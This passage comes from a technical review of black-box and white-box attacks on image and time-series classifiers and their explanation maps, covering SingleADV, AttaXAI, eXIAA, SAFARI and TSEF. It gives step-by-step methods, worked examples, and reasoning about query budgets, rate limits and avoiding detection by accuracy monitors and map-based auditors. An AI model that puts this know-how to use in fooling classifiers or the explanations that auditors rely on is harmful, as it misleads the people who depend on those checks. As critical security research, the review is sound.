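The leakage rate is hard to interpret because SingleADV defines it as the share of tested pictures from other classes that are misclassified. Akhtar and colleagues count a picture only if it gets the target label. The broader definition includes mistakes the classifier would have made without the attack, unless all the test pictures were ones it had labelled correctly. The next table compares each classifier's leakage rate, averaged over interpreters and class pairs, with its ordinary error rate on ImageNet.

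| Classifier | Ordinary error | Leakage rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 28.7% | 33.4% | 4.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.1% | 35.8% | 10.7 |
| DenseNet-169 | 23.8% | 34.2% | 10.4 |
| Inception-V3 | 22.1% | 31.0% | 8.9 |

If Abdukhamidov and colleagues included pictures that the classifier already mislabelled, the pattern adds only about 9 points of error, and most of the "leakage" would occur without any attack. If they tested only pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly, the pattern causes the whole 33%.

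They did filter pictures in this way, keeping those with a correct label and at least 60% confidence, but apparently to get useful gradients while computing the pattern. Two other details suggest that the test set was unfiltered. In a later experiment that reuses some of the same fooling ratios, the ImageNet sample is 50 pictures per class, 50,000 in total, which is the complete set. They also found that the dog-to-goose pattern barely lowered the classifiers' confidence on other classes, which would be strange if a third of the correct labels had disappeared.

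Even 9 points adds up across 999 other classes. If an attacker added the dog-to-goose pattern to all 50,000 test pictures, then at the average rates about 37 of 50 dogs would become geese, and roughly 4,300 other pictures would lose their correct labels. Anyone monitoring the system's accuracy would have a good chance of noticing. The attack affects the source class far more than the others, but "single-class" overstates how selective it is.

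The value of this selectivity depends on where the attacker can add the pattern. Someone who uploads a few dog photographs has no reason to care how the pattern affects pictures of tractors, and would do better to attack each photograph separately. Selectivity is useful to an attacker who can alter everything a system receives, for instance by tampering with a camera feed, because every extra mistake then increases the risk of discovery.

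Abdukhamidov and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their limitations section, writing in the preprint that "the impact on non-source classes was not considered" and in the journal version that it "was not extensively considered". This is odd, because protecting the other classes is one of their four constraints and they measured the leakage. They suggest raising the classifier's confidence in the correct labels of other classes. But the loss on the second half of each batch already rewards that, so an improvement would need something more, such as a heavier weight on that half or a stopping rule that includes leakage.

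SingleADV's advantage over earlier work is also smaller than it first seemed. In the preprint, its average leakage rate was 33%, against 41.5% for the attack by Akhtar and colleagues. The journal version changes the older attack's figure to 36% without explanation, which reduces the advantage from about 8 points to 3. Akhtar and colleagues' own published figures do not resolve the discrepancy, because they used a narrower definition of leakage and twice the pixel change.

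### Training a student on the victim's answers

So far the attacker has needed the classifier's gradients. An outsider can get around this by copying the classifier. The victim serves as the "teacher", and the attacker trains a "student" model to give the same answers:

1. Collect pictures that suit the victim's task. They don't need labels.
2. Send each picture to the victim and record the label it returns.
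3. Train the student on these pictures and labels.
4. Run SingleADV on the student with full access, using an interpreter attached to the student.
5. Add the finished pattern to pictures of the source class and submit them to the victim.

SingleADV needs only labels from the victim, the least a classifier can return. Unlike QuScore, it does not use the victim's outputs to improve the attack once it has the pattern, so the attacker finds out only at the end whether the student is a poor copy.

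The preprint claims that a well-trained student can "guarantee" transfer to the teacher. The journal version omits this claim, which the results do not support.

### A phone app with no interpreter

For a realistic test, Abdukhamidov and colleagues chose Bei Ke, a Google Play app that identifies scenes. They used program analysis tools to find how the app calls its classifier, then called the classifier themselves. They had it label ImageNet training pictures and trained two students on its labels, a VGG-11 and the deeper VGG-16, for 70 rounds each. They attacked both students, using CAM as the interpreter, and tried the resulting patterns on the app with 30 test pictures.

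| Student | Fooling ratio on the student | IoU on the student | Fooling ratio on the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | above 60% | above 0.6 | about 30% |
| VGG-16 | above 70% | above 0.7 | about 50% |

On the app, these rates mean about 9 of 30 pictures for VGG-11 and 15 of 30 for VGG-16. With so few pictures, the true rates could plausibly be 17% to 48% for VGG-11 and 33% to 67% for VGG-16. Abdukhamidov and colleagues argue that a more complex student copies the teacher better. The results suggest this, but the two ranges overlap too much to confirm it.

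The phone test covers only the classifier part of an IDLS. The app has no interpreter, so the test cannot show whether the maps would have stayed the same. The IoU scores come from the student models, which the attacker can fully access.

Abdukhamidov and colleagues also don't name the source and target classes or give the number of scene labels the app uses. They don't report how often the students agreed with the app on unaltered pictures, which would help distinguish a poor copy of the app from a pattern that transfers poorly. They don't report leakage for the app either, so the test doesn't show whether the pattern affects only one class in a black-box setting.

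### The controlled test on ResNet-50

To check the maps, Abdukhamidov and colleagues repeated the procedure with a teacher they could inspect, a ResNet-50. The student was a VGG-16, and both used CAM. They computed the pattern from the student alone. On the teacher, the pattern had a fooling ratio of about 60% and an IoU above 0.6, close to the results on the student.

This is the best evidence that SingleADV works on a black-box IDLS, since the pattern changed the teacher's label and largely preserved its map. But it comes from one pair of models, and the attacker guessed the interpreter correctly. In the ADV² experiments, a wrong guess removed most of the benefit even when the attacker had the right classifier. Abdukhamidov and colleagues didn't test a wrong guess here, and they again report no leakage.

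The preprint goes further and assumes that the phone app's maps would also be highly similar if the app had an interpreter. One successful transfer between two standard networks can't support that, particularly as the pattern fooled the app less often than it fooled the ResNet-50. The journal version leaves out this inference but adds no new black-box experiment. Both versions also report that two defences, preprocessing and adversarial training, greatly reduced the attack's success.

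### What the labels cost

Abdukhamidov and colleagues say the attack takes one query per unlabelled picture, plus one to test the pattern. They give no total, but they describe the pictures as the ImageNet training set from their earlier experiments, with 1,300 per class. The attacker would need about 1.3 million queries if the experiment used all 1,000 classes, or 13,000 if it used only 10. One query for the test is an undercount, because testing a pattern on 30 pictures takes 30 queries.

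Google's image service once had a limit of 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, 1.3 million queries would take 12 hours, and a service could easily notice so many. The phone app is easier to attack because its classifier is inside the app, so an attacker can query it without an outside service counting the requests.

The attacker makes these 1.3 million queries only once. Each additional dog photograph then needs only the final submission, and the same student can produce patterns for other pairs of classes. QuScore needed 438 queries per picture on average against its most difficult victim, so 1.3 million queries would be enough for about 3,000 of its attacks. An attacker with fewer pictures than that would probably use fewer queries by attacking each one individually with QuScore, though QuScore doesn't let the attacker choose the label.

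### Patterns that transfer without a student

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) skipped the labelling altogether. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, they attacked large models that turn images of tissue into features for tasks such as cancer detection. They computed one faint pattern on a single model, UNI2-h, and applied it unchanged to six others. Accuracy at recognising tissue types fell from 97% to 26% on one of these models and from 96% to 49% on another, though they had queried neither model while computing the pattern.

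Their attack has an easier goal than SingleADV because it only has to scramble the features, without aiming for a particular label, sparing any class or preserving a map. While computing the pattern, Wang and colleagues randomly masked parts of the pictures and dropped some of the model's internal connections. This made the pattern weaker on UNI2-h but stronger on the other models, since it could no longer rely on the peculiarities of one network. The finding applies to any attack through a surrogate. SingleADV does no such masking or dropping and keeps optimising until the pattern does well on the student, which may be partly why it lost so much of its strength on the phone app.

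The success of a targeted attack also depends on which target class is chosen. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) describes an attack whose only surrogate is CLIP, a publicly available model trained on pictures with captions. On CIFAR-100, its average success rate over seven victim models was 94% when the target class was "bicycle" and 41% when it was "road". With "road" as the target, it succeeded 15% of the time against a ResNet and 93% against a vision transformer. The proposed explanation is that classifiers recognise some classes by colour or other broad features, which small pixel changes can hardly imitate. SingleADV's three ImageNet targets were all animals. In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, the target was an animal in seven of eight class pairs. The exception was "airplane", and its success rate of 77% was within the range of the others. SingleADV's success rate might still be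 quite different for a target such as "road".

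## Attacks that read the explanation output: AttaXAI and eXIAA

AttaXAI and eXIAA use the maps that the victim returns. An attacker using QuScore or SingleADV never sees those maps. Both of those attacks shape the map on a surrogate and rely on the victim's interpreter to produce a similar one. AttaXAI and eXIAA also have a different goal, to change the map without changing the label.

Noppel and Wressnegger call this a prediction-preserving attack. In their terms, ADV² is explanation-preserving because it changes the label but keeps the map, and an attack that changes both is a dual attack.

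A false explanation map can do harm even when the label is correct. In *eXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo imagine a doctor who gets the right diagnosis from a classifier but prescribes the wrong treatment because the map points to the wrong cause. Some detectors use maps to find altered images, and an attacker who controls the map can produce one that passes the detector's check.

### AttaXAI's loss

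Tamam, Lapid and Sipper posted *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, which describes AttaXAI, in November 2022. The final version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in August 2023.

The attacker has a picture x and wants its map to look like a target map m_t, taken from some other picture. Write s(z) for the full list of class scores that the victim returns for a picture z, and g(z) for the map. The loss is

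$$L(z) = \alpha\,\|g(z) - m_t\|^2 + \beta\,\|s(z) - s(x)\|^2.$$

The first term measures how far the map is from the target, and the second measures how far the scores have moved from their original values. Dombrowski and colleagues minimised the same kind of loss with full access to the network. AttaXAI needs only s(z) and g(z), so an attacker can calculate L from a single reply.

Tamam and colleagues list a small change to the image as one of three goals, but neither term in their loss measures that change, and their algorithm sets no limit on it.

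### Estimating the gradient from replies

The attacker knows L for any picture they send, but not how to change the pixels to lower it. AttaXAI estimates the direction of this change with natural evolution strategies (NES), which average over random probes.

Instead of L at a single picture, NES works with the average of L over a cloud of pictures around x. The cloud is a normal distribution π with standard deviation σ for every pixel value:

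$$J(x) = \int L(z)\,\pi(z \mid x)\,dz.$$

When x moves, only π changes. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, the gradient of J is again an average over the cloud:

$$\nabla_x J = \int L(z)\,\nabla_x \pi(z \mid x)\,dz = \mathbb{E}\left[L(z)\,\nabla_x \log \pi(z \mid x)\right].$$

For a normal distribution, the gradient of log π with respect to x is (z − x)/σ². Writing each probe as z = x + σu, where u is a random direction, and replacing the average with a sample of λ probes gives

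$$\nabla_x J \approx \frac{1}{\lambda\sigma} \sum_{k=1}^{\lambda} L(x + \sigma u_k)\,u_k.$$

The attacker chose every term on the right or can calculate it from a reply. The attacker then moves x a short way against this direction and repeats. (The printed algorithm adds the estimate instead of subtracting it, presumably by mistake, since adding it would raise the loss.) AttaXAI also adjusts σ by the same method.

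### One update with two pixels

As a small example, suppose a model takes two pixels, p and q, and its class score is p² + q². Its Grad map is (2p, 2q). The original picture is (0.6, 0.8), with a score of 1.0 and the map (1.2, 1.6). The attacker wants the map (1.6, 1.2) and the same score. With α = β = 1, the loss starts at 0.32, all of it from the difference between the two maps.

The attacker doesn't know the formula and sends four probes, each of which changes both pixels by 0.1:

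| Direction u | Picture sent | Score returned | Map returned | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.7, 0.9) | 1.30 | (1.4, 1.8) | 0.490 |
| (−1, −1) | (0.5, 0.7) | 0.74 | (1.0, 1.4) | 0.468 |
| (1, −1) | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.98 | (1.4, 1.4) | 0.080 |
| (−1, 1) | (0.5, 0.9) | 1.06 | (1.0, 1.8) | 0.724 |

For the first probe, the map misses the target by (−0.2, 0.6), which contributes 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40, and the score misses by 0.3, which contributes 0.09.

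To estimate the gradient, we multiply each direction by its loss, add the results and divide by λσ = 0.4. This gives (−1.55, 1.66), while the true gradient is (−1.6, 1.6). Subtracting 0.05 times the estimate from the picture gives (0.68, 0.72). The new picture has a score of 0.97 and a map of (1.36, 1.43), so the loss has fallen from 0.32 to 0.12. Further updates would approach (0.8, 0.6), which has exactly the target map and the old score.

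The example works well partly because the probes come in opposite pairs. The loss is never negative, so every probe pulls the estimate toward its own direction, and the attacker then moves the picture the opposite way, even if the probe was a good one. Pairing opposite probes cancels most of this pull. With only the first and third probes, the estimate would be (2.85, 2.05), which has the wrong sign for the first pixel.

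Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used such pairs when they applied NES to ordinary attacks on the label. AttaXAI's printed algorithm draws its probes individually rather than in pairs. Tamam and colleagues also tried Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws more evenly, but found it made no difference to how much the picture changed.

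### Jumps in the map, and too many pixels

Unlike the exact gradient, NES works against Grad without the smoothed ReLU that white-box attackers needed. The average over a cloud of probes changes gradually even where the map jumps, provided the cloud is wide enough to reach a jump. If the map is (3, 1) on one side of a line and (1, 1) on the other, some probes from a point near the line on the (3, 1) side cross it and return (1, 1). The attacker can use these results to work out which way to move without knowing that the network contains ReLUs.

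As with HopSkipJump, the gradient estimate is less accurate for images with more pixels. With 100 pairs of probes, its cosine with the true gradient is only about 0.026 on a 224 by 224 colour image, compared with about 0.18 on a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 values.

At 200 queries per update, a budget of 50,000 queries would allow 250 updates. Dombrowski and colleagues took 1,500 steps for most interpreters and used an exact gradient at each step.

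### Twenty settings, 50,000 queries each

Tamam and colleagues attacked VGG-16 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, and VGG-16 and MobileNet on CIFAR-100. They used five interpreters:

- the plain gradient, which is essentially Grad
- Gradient × Input, which multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value
- guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that sets negative parts to zero on the way back through the network
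- layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which shares out the class score among the neurons of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels
- DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference picture

For each combination they drew 100 random pairs of pictures. One picture of each pair supplied the target map, and AttaXAI altered the other. The budget was 50,000 queries per pair, or 100 million for all 20 combinations.

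For a real attacker, 50,000 queries per picture is a lot but not prohibitive. Ilyas and colleagues quote a 2018 price of $2.40 per thousand queries, after the first 2,500, for a commercial classifier. At that price, attacking one picture with AttaXAI would cost about $114.

The label stayed the same for every image, and the scores hardly moved, with average errors of 0.00004 or less at the end. The next table shows the average squared difference between the attacked map and the target map at five points during the attack.

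| Model | 10,000 queries | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-100 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

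Five times as many queries lowered the error by only 25% to 34%. In many runs the error levelled off after about 25,000 queries, so an attacker could probably halve the number of queries with little increase in error. These averages start at 10,000 queries and don't include the error before the attack, which would be the most useful comparison.

Meanwhile, the picture kept getting worse. Its average squared difference from the original rose from 0.010 after 10,000 queries to about 0.033 after 50,000 for all four models. (For Inception-v3 the last printed value is 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, almost certainly a misprint for 3.3 × 10⁻².)

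If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.033 means a typical change of 0.18 per value, or 46 brightness levels, which anyone would notice. If the error was measured on standardised images, the usual input for these networks, the typical change is closer to 0.04, or 10 levels. Tamam and colleagues don't specify which scale they used, though they describe the changes as barely noticeable. On either scale, the typical change is larger than the maximum of 0.031 that ADV² allowed.

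### Is an error of 10⁻¹⁰ small?

The size of the error depends on how the maps are scaled, so the ImageNet errors are probably no better than the CIFAR-100 errors, even though they are about a thousand times smaller.

Dombrowski and colleagues scale every map so that its values add up to 1. For example, the four-cell maps (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) have a mean squared difference of 0.05. If each cell is split into four equal cells, every value has to shrink to a quarter to keep the total at 1. The mean squared difference then falls to about 0.003, which is 16 times smaller, even though the two heat maps look the same as before.

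A 224 by 224 ImageNet map has 49 times as many positions as a 32 by 32 CIFAR map, so under this scaling the same visible mismatch gives an error 49² = 2,401 times smaller on ImageNet. VGG-16's CIFAR-100 error of 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ would correspond to 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ on ImageNet. Its actual ImageNet error is more than twice that, 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the attack did worse there. Inception-v3 normally takes 299 by 299 pictures. If it did here, its error, the lowest in the table, could be the worst of the four after adjusting for map size.

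Tamam and colleagues don't explain how they scaled their maps, so this is a guess, but the weights in their loss support it. They set α to 10¹¹ on ImageNet and 10⁷ on CIFAR-100, following Dombrowski and colleagues, who used the same values on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, respectively. These weights would make sense if both groups scaled their maps the same way.

The map's scale also matters for judging whether the attack succeeded. If an ImageNet map adds up to 1, its average value is 1/50,176, or 0.00002. An error of 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ then means a typical miss of 0.000028 per position, which is more than the average value. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, Tamam and colleagues report that most settings reached about 10⁻¹⁰ for every interpreter except guided backpropagation. On the same scale, that would be a typical miss of half the average value.

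Such a map could still look right if its few brightest spots are in the right places, and in the sample pictures the attacked maps do closely resemble their targets. But we can't tell from the numbers alone whether a map looks right. Tamam and colleagues note that a smaller distance doesn't always mean a more convincing attack, and call for a better measure.

### Which interpreters moved most easily

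The plain gradient had the lowest errors in every experiment, so Tamam and colleagues consider it the least robust of the five explanation methods. Guided backpropagation was usually the hardest to manipulate, and for VGG-16 on ImageNet its error was about ten times that of the others. For Inception-v3, however, it was among the easiest.

This ranking has a scaling problem too, even for pictures of one size. Some interpreters spread their values over much of the picture, while others concentrate them on a few pixels. If two maps each spread a total of 1 evenly over 1,000 positions and have none in common, the sum of their squared differences is 0.002. If they use only 100 positions each, the sum is 0.02. The attack has failed completely in both cases, but the error is ten times larger in the second. An interpreter with sparser maps can therefore appear more robust than it is, and some of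 guided backpropagation's tenfold advantage may come from this.

Comparing VGG-16 with MobileNet on CIFAR-100 is safer because the maps are the same size. MobileNet's errors were higher for every interpreter. Tamam and colleagues suspect that VGG-16 is easier to manipulate because it has more parameters, but two networks are too few to test that.

### eXIAA: one blend with a picture of the runner-up class

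eXIAA, from November 2025, needs no gradient estimate and no repeated updates. It also has a much looser goal. AttaXAI aims for a particular map, while eXIAA only tries to make the map as different as possible from the original. The attack has three stages:

1. Send the original picture, say a dog, to the classifier and note the class with the second-highest probability, say "cat". From a collection of cat pictures, pick the one that the classifier most confidently labels "cat".
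2. Get the interpreter's map for this cat picture and find the values that count most strongly in favour of "cat". The attacker keeps a fraction k of the positive ones.
3. Blend the cat picture into the dog picture at those positions only.

At a selected position, the new value is

$$\hat{x} = (1 - \alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\bar{x},$$

where x is the dog picture's value, x̄ is the cat picture's, and α is now the strength of the blend. With α = 0.06, a value of 0.50 in the dog picture and 0.90 in the cat picture gives 0.524, a change of six brightness levels. No value can change by more than α, so α = 0.03 keeps the attack within the limit that ADV² used.

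The idea is to add faint evidence for the runner-up, the class to which the model already gives the second-highest probability. Pesce and colleagues tested all the other classes as sources of pictures on CIFAR-10, and none worked better than the runner-up. They also found that pictures the classifier labelled less confidently changed the maps less.

### The access eXIAA needs

Pesce and colleagues describe the attack as needing only the model's predictions and explanations. In detail, the attacker needs:

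- the classifier's ranking of classes for the original picture
- a collection of pictures of the runner-up class, with the classifier's confidence for each
- the interpreter's map for one of those pictures, as numbers for each pixel and colour channel

The attack never uses the map of the picture it alters. If there are 50 candidate pictures and the victim returns a map with every reply, the attack would take about 51 queries, about a thousandth of AttaXAI's query budget. The attacker could also reuse the chosen cat picture for every other picture whose runner-up class is "cat".

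The third item might be the hardest to get. A service that displays a coloured heat map has usually merged the three colour channels and may have dropped the sign, so the attacker could see which pixels matter, but not which of their channels matter or whether they count for or against the label. The attacker could instead blend in all three channels at the brightest pixels, but Pesce and colleagues didn't test this.

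### How much of the change is just noise

The main tests used a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, ViT-B16, with pictures from 500 ImageNet classes. For each picture, Pesce and colleagues tried three pictures of the runner-up class, five values of α from 0.03 to 0.15 and ten values of k from 0.01 to 0.8. The interpreters were Grad, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT maps over several reference pictures.

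They measured the change in a map as the sum of absolute differences divided by the sum of absolute values in the original map. If a two-cell map goes from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8), the change is 1.2/1.0, or 120%. Two maps with the same total and no overlap differ by 200%. As a baseline, they added Gaussian noise to the original image.

Here are the results for α = 0.06 and k = 0.2. The last column is the average change in the classifier's confidence in its original label, in percentage points.

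| Model | Interpreter | Map change, eXIAA | Map change, noise | Confidence change, eXIAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Grad | 68.9% | 58.3% | 3.3 |
| ResNet-18 | Integrated gradients | 71.5% | 63.0% | 3.2 |
| ResNet-18 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 66.9% | 58.1% | 3.2 |
| ViT-B16 | Grad | 84.7% | 49.2% | 2.1 |
| ViT-B16 | Integrated gradients | 76.8% | 33.1% | 3.5 |
| ViT-B16 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 129.3% | 68.7% | 3.3 |

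On the ResNet-18, noise alone produced 85% to 88% as much change as eXIAA. An attacker can add noise without any queries, so carefully choosing a cat picture and its features gains very little there. On the transformer, eXIAA's gain over noise is large for all three interpreters.

On the ResNet-18, noise changed the integrated gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP maps more than eXIAA did at every value of α when k = 0.01. This setting uses the fewest features, so the attack should be hardest to detect there. Pesce and colleagues write that their method "significantly outperforms the baseline", which is true of the transformer but too strong for the ResNet-18.

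Stronger blends change the maps much more. On the transformer with DeepLIFT SHAP, the map change reached 189% at α = 0.15 and k = 0.8, but the confidence moved by 13 points and some values in the picture could change by 38 brightness levels. Pesce and colleagues also compared the pictures by structural similarity, without asking people to look at them, and found that the altered ones stayed close to the originals, though less close than the noisy ones.

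These results are hard to interpret, partly because the average change in confidence doesn't show how many pictures kept their label. If the classifier gave a picture 45% "dog" and 43% "cat", the attack could easily change the label to "cat" by adding evidence for that class, while the confidence in "dog" barely moved.

Second, the measure counts a change in the overall scale of a map's values as a change in the explanation. If every value doubles, the measured change is 100%, although the heat map would look the same. Noppel and Wressnegger include a free scaling factor in their definitions of robustness so that only relative differences count. Pesce and colleagues don't mention any such correction, and it could lower the figures for both eXIAA and the noise.

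### If the label had to change as well

Both attacks leave the label unchanged, which makes AttaXAI's problem much easier. The second term of its loss starts at zero, the best possible value, and the attack only has to avoid raising it. To get the label "goose", the attacker would replace that term with one that rewards a high probability of "goose", as in the joint loss of ADV².

The estimation method would stay the same. Ilyas and colleagues had already used NES to reach a chosen class, though without controlling a map. Against an Inception-v3, with random target classes and pixel changes of up to 0.05, their attack succeeded 99.2% of the time and took a median of 11,550 queries. When the model returned only the top class and its score, the median rose to 49,624. A joint attack would use the same queries for both terms, because each reply contains the scores and the map.

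But the two terms would now conflict, as the two-pixel model from before shows. Suppose it returns "goose" when the score is above 1.2, and the attacker wants that label while the map stays at (1.2, 1.6). In this model the score always equals the sum of the squared map values divided by 4, so keeping the map unchanged keeps the score at 1.0, and no picture meets both conditions. If the prediction term is the squared distance to a score of 1.2 and both weights are 1, the best compromise has a score of about 1.10, and the label is still "dog". A heavier weight on the prediction term brings the score closer to 1.2 but moves the map further from (1.2, 1.6).

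Real networks leave far more room to satisfy both conditions, and ADV² usually did so, but it had exact gradients. If an attacker estimates the gradients from probes, whichever term is steeper at that point dominates the estimate, and the signal from the other can be lost in the noise.

The changing label also makes a joint attack harder. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that when the predicted class changes, so does the subject of the explanation, for example from why the picture is a dog to why it is a cat. AttaXAI always uses the map for the original label, but a joint attacker needs the map for "goose". A service that explains only its top label returns maps for other classes until it classifies the picture as a goose.

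*SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) comes close to a joint attack by queries alone. It uses a genetic search to test how robust a classifier and its interpreter are, with access only to the inputs and outputs of both. One version of the search changes the map while keeping the label, and another changes the label while keeping the map. The second version handles its competing aims in order.

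At first, the fitness of each altered picture is the probability of the most likely wrong class minus the probability of the true class. Once more than half of the population has a wrong label, the search switches to a second fitness function. If the maps are compared by correlation, which is one of the options, the fitness of a mislabelled picture is the correlation between its map and the original map, and the fitness of a correctly labelled picture is the negative of that correlation. A picture labelled "wolf" with a correlation of 0.5 therefore scores higher than one with 0.3, and both score higher than any picture still labelled "dog".

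Huang and colleagues found that no single interpreter was the most robust against both kinds of change. They first posted their work in August 2022, three months before AttaXAI. This casts doubt on Tamam and colleagues' claim that AttaXAI was the first black-box attack on gradient-based explanations of image classifiers.

Like QuScore, SAFARI accepts any wrong label. An attacker could aim it at "goose" with a small change, replacing the strongest wrong class with "goose" in the first fitness function and changing the test for a wrong label in the same way. No published test of that version appears to exist. DBAA may be a targeted attack of this kind, since its pictures get a chosen label and keep similar maps, but it is unclear from the abstract whether those maps come from the victim.

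## Beyond photographs: time series and vision-language models

The attacks described so far target classifiers of photographs, and most tests used convolutional networks designed in the 2010s, such as VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Two studies from 2026 try similar attacks on other models. One, from February, attacks classifiers of time series, such as heart recordings, and the other, from May, attacks CLIP, which matches pictures with text.

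Both attackers have more than query access. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, the attacker has full access to the classifier and the interpreter. Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, call their attack "grey-box", but it relies on gradients and the model's internal image features.

### Labels and maps for a time series

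A time series is a table with a row for each time step and a column for each channel. A single-lead heart recording (ECG) has one column, while a set of motion sensors might have 17. The attribution map has the same shape and marks the time steps and channels that contributed to the label.

Like ADV², the February attack, TSEF (Time Series Explanation Fooler), aims to produce a chosen wrong label together with a chosen map. In the main experiments, the wrong label is random and the map suits the true class. For example, a heartbeat with a conduction fault might get the label "normal", while the map still marks the part of the beat that reveals the fault.

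The researchers attacked integrated gradients (IG) and two interpreters designed for time series, TimeX and TimeX++. *TimeX++* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to give each position a probability of being relevant. Training rewards selections that are enough for the classifier to return the same label and penalises large or scattered ones. The earlier TimeX also learns to select positions, but it has to retrain a copy of the classifier on masked series. Like RTS, both methods predict their maps with a trained network.

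### Choosing when and how to change the signal

A plausible map for a time series usually marks one short stretch and little else. The researchers argue that ordinary gradient attacks spoil such a map because they change every value at once, and each change can add a little importance outside the stretch. For a single sign-gradient step aimed only at the label, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|A(\tilde{x})\|_{1,\Omega^c} \ge c\,\varepsilon\,(d - |\Omega|).$$

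The left side is the expected total importance outside the stretch Ω, d is the number of values in the series, and c is a constant. If a step adds 0.02 to the importance of each of the 385 values outside a 15-value stretch, the stray importance totals 7.7. If the map gives each value inside the stretch an importance of 1, the total there is 15, about twice as much.

The proof assumes that a fixed share of the outside positions respond to the step at some minimum rate, which is most of what the proof is meant to show. This assumption fails for a linear classifier, whose Grad map does not respond at all. The proof also doesn't cover attacks like ADV², whose steps take the map into account.

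TSEF limits where the changes go. It repeats two stages about 100 times:

1. Find the positions whose removal would bring the series closest to the chosen label and map. Penalties keep this selection small and connected.
2. Split the selected stretch into frequencies with a Fourier transform, multiply the strength of each frequency by a factor between 0 and 2, and put the stretch back. The attacker uses gradients of the label and map losses to choose the factors.

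For example, the stretch (2, 0, 2, 0) is an average of 1 plus an alternation of +1 and −1. Halving the alternation gives (1.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5), which rises and falls at the same rate but by smaller amounts. No value may change by more than 10% of the series' range, whereas ADV² limited pixel changes to about 3% of the pixel range.

Each round takes 10 steps on the selection and 20 on the frequencies, so TSEF uses about 3,000 gradient steps. The researchers gave PGD and their adapted version of ADV² at most 300 steps, fewer than in the original ADV² tests. These lower step counts may explain part of TSEF's advantage.

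### Measuring alignment by rank

The main measure of alignment is the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. The evaluator selects positions in the map in order of value, from highest to lowest. At each step, precision is the share of selected positions that belong to the reference explanation, and recall is the share of the reference positions that have been selected.

Suppose a map is (0.1, 0.9, 0.6, 0.7, 0.2) and the reference consists of positions 2 and 3. The highest value, at position 2, is a hit, so precision is 1. The next highest, at position 4, is a miss, and the third, at position 3, is a hit, which makes precision 2/3. Averaging the precision at the two hits gives an AUPRC of 0.83. Because AUPRC uses only the ranking, it avoids the choice of threshold that makes IoU scores hard to compare.

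Two other measures, AUP and AUR, are the averages of precision and recall, respectively, over all cutoffs between 0 and 1, so they also depend on how large the values are. In the example, recall is 1 for cutoffs up to 0.6, 0.5 for cutoffs from there to 0.9, and 0 above that, so the AUR is 0.75.

### The same success rate with a very different map

The clearest results come from LowVar, a synthetic dataset of time series, each with two channels of 200 steps. In each series, one stretch of one channel contains noise that varies unusually little. The class depends on which channel this is and on whether the noise is centred on 1.5 or −1.5, so the correct explanation is known exactly. The classifier is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

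| Interpreter | Attack | Reached the chosen label | Alignment (AUPRC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeX++ | PGD | 84.6% | 0.258 |
| TimeX++ | ADV², adapted | 79.5% | 0.617 |
| TimeX++ | TSEF | 84.8% | 0.845 |
| TimeX++ | Random changes | 1.4% | 0.786 |
| IG | PGD | 84.3% | 0.191 |
| IG | ADV², adapted | 83.8% | 0.417 |
| IG | TSEF | 85.2% | 0.545 |

With TimeX++, PGD and TSEF produced the chosen label equally often, but only PGD badly degraded the explanation map. PGD also scored much lower than TSEF on AUP (0.194 against 0.760) and AUR (0.318 against 0.800). With TimeX, TSEF had a success rate of 83.5% and an alignment of 0.751.

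TSEF's maps fit the reference better than the maps of randomly changed series, even though most of those series kept their correct label. This is possible because TSEF aims for the true location of the quiet stretch, whatever the interpreter showed before the attack. An auditor might instead compare the map with the one from before the attack. When the researchers used that original map as the target, TSEF did about as well, with 88.4% success and an alignment of 0.834.

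LowVar is an extreme case. On ECG data with TimeX++, PGD had a success rate of 94.6% and an alignment of 0.639, while TSEF had a success rate of 95.1% and an alignment of 0.713. Random changes gave an alignment of 0.636, so PGD disturbed the ECG maps no more than noise did. By this measure, an auditor would have had little chance of noticing even PGD, the ordinary attack.

On PAM, a motion-sensor dataset, TSEF's success rate was 61.4%. On brain recordings from the Epilepsy dataset, every attack failed to change "seizure" to "no seizure" about 80% of the time. TSEF's maps there were very close to the originals, but this is of little use to an attacker because the label usually didn't change.

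### Why integrated gradients resisted more

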